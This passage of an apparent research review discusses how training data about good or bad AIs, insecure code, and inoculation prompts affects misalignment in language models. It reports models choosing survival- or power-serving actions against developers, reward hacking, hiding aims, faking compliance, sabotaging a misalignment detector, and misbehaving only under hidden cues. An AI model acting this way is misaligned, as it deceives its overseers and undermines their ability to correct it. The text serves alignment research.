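Of these four teams, only Tice and colleagues directly compared documents about good AIs with documents about bad ones. They wrote questions that put an AI in a high-stakes situation and offered it a good action and a *misaligned* one. The misaligned action typically served the AI's survival or power against its developers' wishes. For each of 2,671 questions, they generated thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation, including news reports, research papers and film plots. The AI took the good action in one set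 of documents and the misaligned action in the other.

The table shows how often models with 6.9 billion parameters chose the misaligned action. The last column gives the rate after further training as an assistant, with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Documents added | When added | Base model | After assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| AI behaves badly | Throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
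| AI behaves badly | Final 1% of pretraining | 73.5% | 42.6% |
| AI behaves well | Throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| AI behaves well | Final 1% of pretraining | 0.9% | 9.4% |

The good examples also helped on 1,503 questions for which the researchers had written no documents. When the researchers added bad examples throughout pretraining, the model behaved better after assistant training than one given no added documents, but the harm persisted when they added them only at the end. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier to correct in later training, which would fit the earlier research on toxic text.

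It's unclear whether the documents about bad AIs condemned them. The main description of the documents specifies what the AI chose and why it avoided the alternative, but not the writer's attitude. Some of the news reports may well have been disapproving. The researchers didn't compare documents that condemned the AI with documents that didn't, so the experiment can't show what effect condemnation has.

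A second comparison is only weak evidence. The researchers also trained a model on web text with most writing about AI removed. It chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the model trained on unfiltered text. They designed the filter to catch fiction about evil machines and writing about the dangers of AI, neither of which usually presents AI misconduct as admirable. If that material caused the difference, the disapproving framing didn't prevent the harm. But the filter mainly caught technical documents, articles and essays on subjects such as science, software and military affairs, and removing those could equally explain the result.

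Fiction about good AIs worked less well than the targeted documents. One set of stories added a loyal AI companion to classics such as *Huckleberry Finn*. Tice and colleagues note that the AI in their stories was often not the main character, much of the text was scenery and plot, and the stories were mostly about everyday matters. Kutasov and colleagues got better results with stories that followed the AI's own decisions. The models and tests also differed, so the cause is uncertain, but a virtuous minor character may take up too little of a story to have much influence.

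### Resemblance or moral frame

There is better evidence for the effect of resemblance than for the effect of moral framing, partly because researchers have tested resemblance more carefully. The university experiment changed only one name in its story, but none of these studies changed only the moral judgement in a story about a schemer.

The two explanations may overlap. A narrator who calls Rudd a cheat from the first page might make him seem less like the assistant and so weaken his influence. Condemnation might also work by introducing a second character who resembles the assistant more than the schemer does. The success of the advice transcripts fits this idea. If so, a judge who calmly explained to Rudd what he had done to Mrs Tansley could help more than a narrator who called him wicked, while a judge who ranted might not help at all.

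The explanations make different predictions about a charming, knowledgeable swindler whom the author plainly condemns. The assistant should take little from him if the moral frame matters most, but more from him than from an honest boor if resemblance to the assistant matters most. Samuel Johnson worried that readers would forgive such characters because they were good company, but a model might copy them because they talk the way it does.

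Researchers could test this with the method from *Story Imprinting*, which generates the dialogue first and adds the narration afterwards. They could write four narrations for each of the same 2,000 revenge dialogues. The narrator would stay neutral in the first and condemn the helper in the second. In the third, a polite, well-informed bystander would explain what was wrong with the advice. The fourth would add the same amount of irrelevant description, because any extra text dilutes the sabotage. Researchers could also write versions in which the helper is dismissive before the insult, to test whether condemnation reduces revenge as much when the helper is nothing like the assistant.

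## When a prompt or later training removes the frame

Even if a condemning narrator made an assistant less vengeful, the hopeful argument would still need its third premise, that the frame is active when the model acts. Suppose a debt-collection firm gives a model an email account and asks it to recover £900 from Mrs Tansley. The judgement that Rudd's trick was wicked could be absent during that task for at least three reasons.

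A prompt may not include a moral frame. For example, a request to draft a letter in the bank's name contains no blame, and such a bare instruction makes neutral text more likely to follow, as the mixture over frames predicts. The model may still retain the moral judgement and produce it when asked, as OLMo did in the case of Dana's hospital.

The prompt may supply a different frame. The firm could describe the letter as a sample for staff training, or present the whole job as a game, where deceit is often allowed. Such descriptions are sometimes true, so a model can't ignore them.

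Later training may instead have tied the conduct to a narrow cue. The model then writes honest letters until a prompt resembles the text from which it learned to write false ones, so a developer who doesn't know the cue will see only the honest letters.

### The same code, with and without an excuse

*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehavior that appears after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the assistant always supplied insecure code. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. On questions unrelated to programming, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a later paper by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, reports that 20% of answers were misaligned, rising to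 65% when the prompt evoked coding. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen model built for coding.

Betley's team also trained models on a control set with the same insecure code, but in which users had explicitly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models didn't become broadly misaligned. The team's explanation was that an assistant can write flawed code for a teacher without any bad motive, whereas slipping flaws into a customer's program suggests malice.

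The assistant's answers were identical in both sets, so the difference must have come from the requests. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that models trained on the teaching version still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original. The excuse changed only their other behaviour. Enkhbayar's experiment with warnings measured insecure code, so it could not have detected a change like that.

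### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

*Inoculation prompting* deliberately uses this effect. The developer adds an instruction during training that asks for or permits the bad behaviour, then removes it when the model is in use. In a simple demonstration, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

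An instruction describing the assistant as malicious greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code and from reward hacking. It also worked on a training set that had caused some emergent misalignment despite containing nothing harmful. In that set, the assistant expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

The method may work because an instruction that already makes flawed code likely reduces the loss on that code, so there is less pressure to change how the model behaves everywhere else. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Shifting the Gradient* that such prompts lower the loss on text showing the unwanted trait, though they don't consider this a complete explanation. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), who developed the method in parallel and also called their paper *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the prompts that best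 brought out a behaviour before training were best at preventing it.

Anthropic tried the method in reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes the study, in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and also began to hide its aims and pretend to follow safety rules. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misalignment. Strict warnings against cheating increased this wider misconduct. Giving the model permission to cheat during training reduced it by 75 to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues.

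The effect of the warnings poses a problem for the hopeful argument. Training rewarded the model for cheating even though its context prohibited it, so the model may have learned to be the kind of assistant that breaks rules. A story is different because its narrator condemns Rudd, not the model. Even so, developers shouldn't assume that more condemnation near a bad act will make a model behave better.

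Inoculation also shows that removing a frame can be useful. The model has permission to misbehave in training, and much of the misconduct disappears when that permission is absent in use. These experiments didn't test whether condemnation works the same way, but if it does, a model that learned restraint from text full of blame might lose some of that restraint when a prompt contains no blame.

### What ordinary questions miss

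Dubiński and colleagues tested whether common remedies remove emergent misalignment or only hide it. They asked models eight open-ended questions from the original study, such as how to make a quick buck. They then repeated the questions with cues that resembled the training data, such as a request to format the answer like code. They call misconduct that appears only with such a cue *conditional misalignment*.

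| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

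GPT-4o's rate of misconduct on ordinary questions stayed below 0.4% even when insecure code made up 90% of its training examples, so a small share of ordinary chat was enough to hide nearly all the misconduct. When questions used the code-like format, the rate was 25.0% with 90% insecure code and still 22.3% with 20%.

If a tenth of this model's work came in the code-like format, with a misconduct rate of 22.3% there and 0.4% elsewhere, its overall rate would be about 2.6%, more than six times the rate on ordinary questions.

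The cue can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisoned fish dishes. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

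Ordinary chat worked better as a separate, later stage of training. After 10,000 chats, the rate with the code-like format fell to 0.41%, compared with zero for a model that had never been trained on insecure code. Later safety training was less successful at Anthropic, where MacDiarmid's team found that it removed the misconduct from chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it on some tests of the model as an agent.

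The teaching control was also less free of misalignment than it had looked. When the researchers reworded the questions to sound like requests for class materials, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording, so the wording alone didn't cause the misalignment. GPT-4o reached only 0.3%, and 0.4% with a coding template, so the original finding largely holds for that model. Tan and colleagues had already seen a weaker effect, in which a mention of teaching a cybersecurity class occasionally led to misaligned answers.

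A teacher's request justifies writing a flawed program for students, but in the researchers' example it led GPT-4.1 to write that women belong in the kitchen. The words that made the flawed code innocent in training had become a cue for misconduct on other subjects, which would be strange if the model had learned what the request justifies.

### Why removing the instruction can leave a cue behind

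Inoculated models can have the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction describing the code as malicious. Later instructions to be honest or seek the truth brought back misaligned answers in this model, but did not produce them in the original model or one trained on secure code.

A more extreme experiment trained a model on 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the trained model called itself Hitler in 31% of replies when a question used the format of those answers. Inoculation suppressed this in nine of ten training runs. In those nine, restoring the training instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%, and some instructions with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back. But with a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned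 only under instructions very similar to that prompt.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, measured how restoring the training instruction affected a smaller Qwen model. Across five kinds of harmful advice used in training, inoculated models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without an instruction and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction. That instruction asked for malice, so part of the increase may be obedience, but obedience can't explain why instructions to be honest had a similar effect in GPT-4.1.

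Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, offer a simple account of how clean examples can strengthen a cue. Imagine that a model explains bad conduct by giving weights to two features of a training example:

conduct = a × task + b × cue

Task and cue are 1 when present and 0 when absent, and conduct is 1 when bad and 0 when good. If every example is bad and has both features, any weights that add up to 1 fit equally well, so the model can attribute the conduct to the task. If the data also includes good examples of the same task without the cue, the task's weight a must be 0 and the cue's weight b must be 1. The model then learns that the cue predicts the bad conduct.

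The team tested this with reward hacking and a prompt that permitted it. A Qwen model trained only on examples of reward hacking with that prompt gave misaligned answers under it 6.7% of the time, about as often as the original model. When good examples with an ordinary prompt made up 80% of a training set of the same size, the rate under the permissive prompt rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the ordinary prompt didn't change.

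So a developer could inspect a set of bad examples, train on it alone, find little harm, and still get a worse model after mixing those examples with good text. Pretraining mixes good and bad text on a huge scale. If something similar happens there, honest business letters could help teach a model which settings go with fraud. Clarke and colleagues studied small fine-tuning sets, so this is an analogy.

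### What reduces the hidden misconduct

Dubiński and colleagues found that the remedies often eliminated misconduct in answers to ordinary questions and reduced it when prompts contained cues, although the Hitler persona was an exception.

The source of the training text also matters. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. When another model had written the answers, restoring that prompt led to misaligned answers on other subjects 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, which makes the data *on-policy*, the rate was 11.6%, and prompts that were only similar to the original, or opposite to it, had no effect. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

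For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate with the training prompt was 18.4% in an experiment without written reasoning, 3.1% when the training answers included reasoning, and 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning from those same answers. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than the reasoning, perhaps the format or the answers themselves. The reasoning still seemed to help somewhat. It can explain that the user wants a wrong answer, which supplies a frame in the assistant's own voice.

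These differences may explain Anthropic's better results with inoculation. Its model learned from its own output and reasoned throughout, and the tests left out the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues also suspect that inoculation works less well for things people already strongly associate with evil, and that association is stronger for Hitler than for gaming a programming test.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the method by giving the permissive prompt only to examples that contained bad conduct. They also paired a small set of clean examples with many different ordinary prompts, repeating these examples until they made up a quarter of the training data. Bad conduct under ordinary prompts fell, and emergent misalignment was lower than with standard inoculation in all three tests on harmful advice. Mistaking bad examples for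 clean ones undid much of the benefit.

This is consistent with the findings of Clarke and colleagues. In both studies, clean examples helped confine bad conduct to the permissive prompt. Dymkiewicz and colleagues mainly measured the improvement under other prompts, while Clarke and colleagues measured the bad conduct that remained under the permissive one. Dymkiewicz and colleagues could also reduce that remaining conduct by including some clean answers under the permissive prompt, but the prompt could still elicit a good deal of it.

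Another repair restores the old prompt and trains the model on the good answers it gave without that prompt. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a test of this repair on three models and three harmful training sets. Gautam and Shah (2026) report in *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting* that it reduced misconduct with few resources. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), misconduct was less likely to spread to related prompts when inoculation was combined with examples of a model reporting on itself.

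### A judgement or a cue

Several results show that the meaning of a training prompt matters. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled a successful prompt but didn't mention the errors in the code, and it gave no protection. Grant and colleagues trained a model to be "evil" and found that random sentences left 97% of the trait in place and neutral instructions left 95%. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that prompts describing the bad behaviour outperformed placebos, and that some of the protection lasted even when the training prompt was present.

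But a model can respond to a prompt's meaning without grasping a reason. Tan and colleagues also trained models on number lists written by a model with a preference for owls, and training on such lists can pass on the preference. A training prompt about owls prevented this whether it described loving or hating them, but one about loving birds did not.

Kwon and colleagues' results suggest that a cue can be quite abstract. The more a model's hidden states under a new prompt resembled those during its inoculated training, the more misconduct tended to return, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 in the smaller of two models. The correlation was 0.67 for similarity of meaning, which a separate text model measured. The evidence is only correlational, but it implies that a developer can't find every cue by looking for prompts that read like the original.

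O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used documents closer to moral commentary. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on about 300 million tokens of text in which AIs behave badly only in a marked mode. In one document, the AI plays down the signs of a heart attack, and a researcher's note explains that it would normally send the person to emergency services. The team then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, using a prompt that placed it in that mode.

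Outside the mode, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same prompts but without the documents. Its rate of wider misconduct was 17%, compared with 41%. Part of these reductions came from having a special mode. Documents about harmless behaviour, such as an AI that related everything to baking, reduced wider misconduct by about 13 points on average, compared with 20 for documents about bad behaviour. For risky advice, the reductions were 9 and 32 points, so the content mattered much more there.

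Bad behavior also occurred outside the mode. Prompts that described a similar mode in ordinary words raised the rate of risky advice from 21% to between 38% and 51%. In a version that used reinforcement learning, the model often still misbehaved when told it was *not* in the mode, though this varied between training runs. The method didn't outperform ordinary inoculation, and it didn't work consistently in a smaller model.

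Evidence from inside models is more encouraging about judgement. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied how 14 models complete phrases with verdicts such as "wrong". In each model they located ten attention heads, which carry information between tokens. These heads contributed equally to moral judgements and to judgements of prudence, manners, taste or evidence. On scenarios from an ethics test, removing them erased 37 to 39% of the distinction between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, while removing random heads erased 1 to 3%. The heads mattered even when the prompt didn't ask for a judgement.

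So these models evaluate conduct even when a prompt doesn't use moral language. But most of the features that had seemed specific to morality were detecting the word "morally". The study also measured the models' verdicts rather than their actions, so a model could pass its tests and still send Mrs Tansley the letter.

Suppressing bad conduct also doesn't show that a model has learned what to do instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models on users' false claims about greatest common divisors and found that inoculation rarely led them to give the right answer.

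To tell a judgement from a cue, researchers need to change the reason and the wording separately. Suppose they train a model to write forged bank letters, always with a note that the bank wants samples for staff training:

| Later prompt | Model that learned the reason | Model that learned the wording |
|---|---|---|
| The same note | Writes the sample and stays honest otherwise | Writes the sample and may deceive in other matters |
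| Nearly the same note, but the bank has refused permission | Declines | Writes the letter |
| The same permission in very different words | Writes the sample | Declines |
| No mention of the bank or permission | Declines | Declines |

Ordinary safety questions resemble the last row, where both models behave well. A model whose learned cue was a general topic might also write the sample in the third row, so refusing permission is the most informative test. Misconduct after opposite or negated instructions suggests that a model was responding more to a cue than to a reason.

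The same approach would work for condemnation. In the training stories, a narrator would call Rudd wicked whenever he deceived Mrs Tansley without her agreement, and never when she had agreed to join a security exercise. The test prompts would then separate condemnation from consent. A model that had learned why the swindle was wrong would refuse to deceive someone who hadn't agreed, even if the prompt contained no condemnation. If it refused only when the prompt called such tricks wicked, it would have learned to treat condemnation as a cue to refuse.
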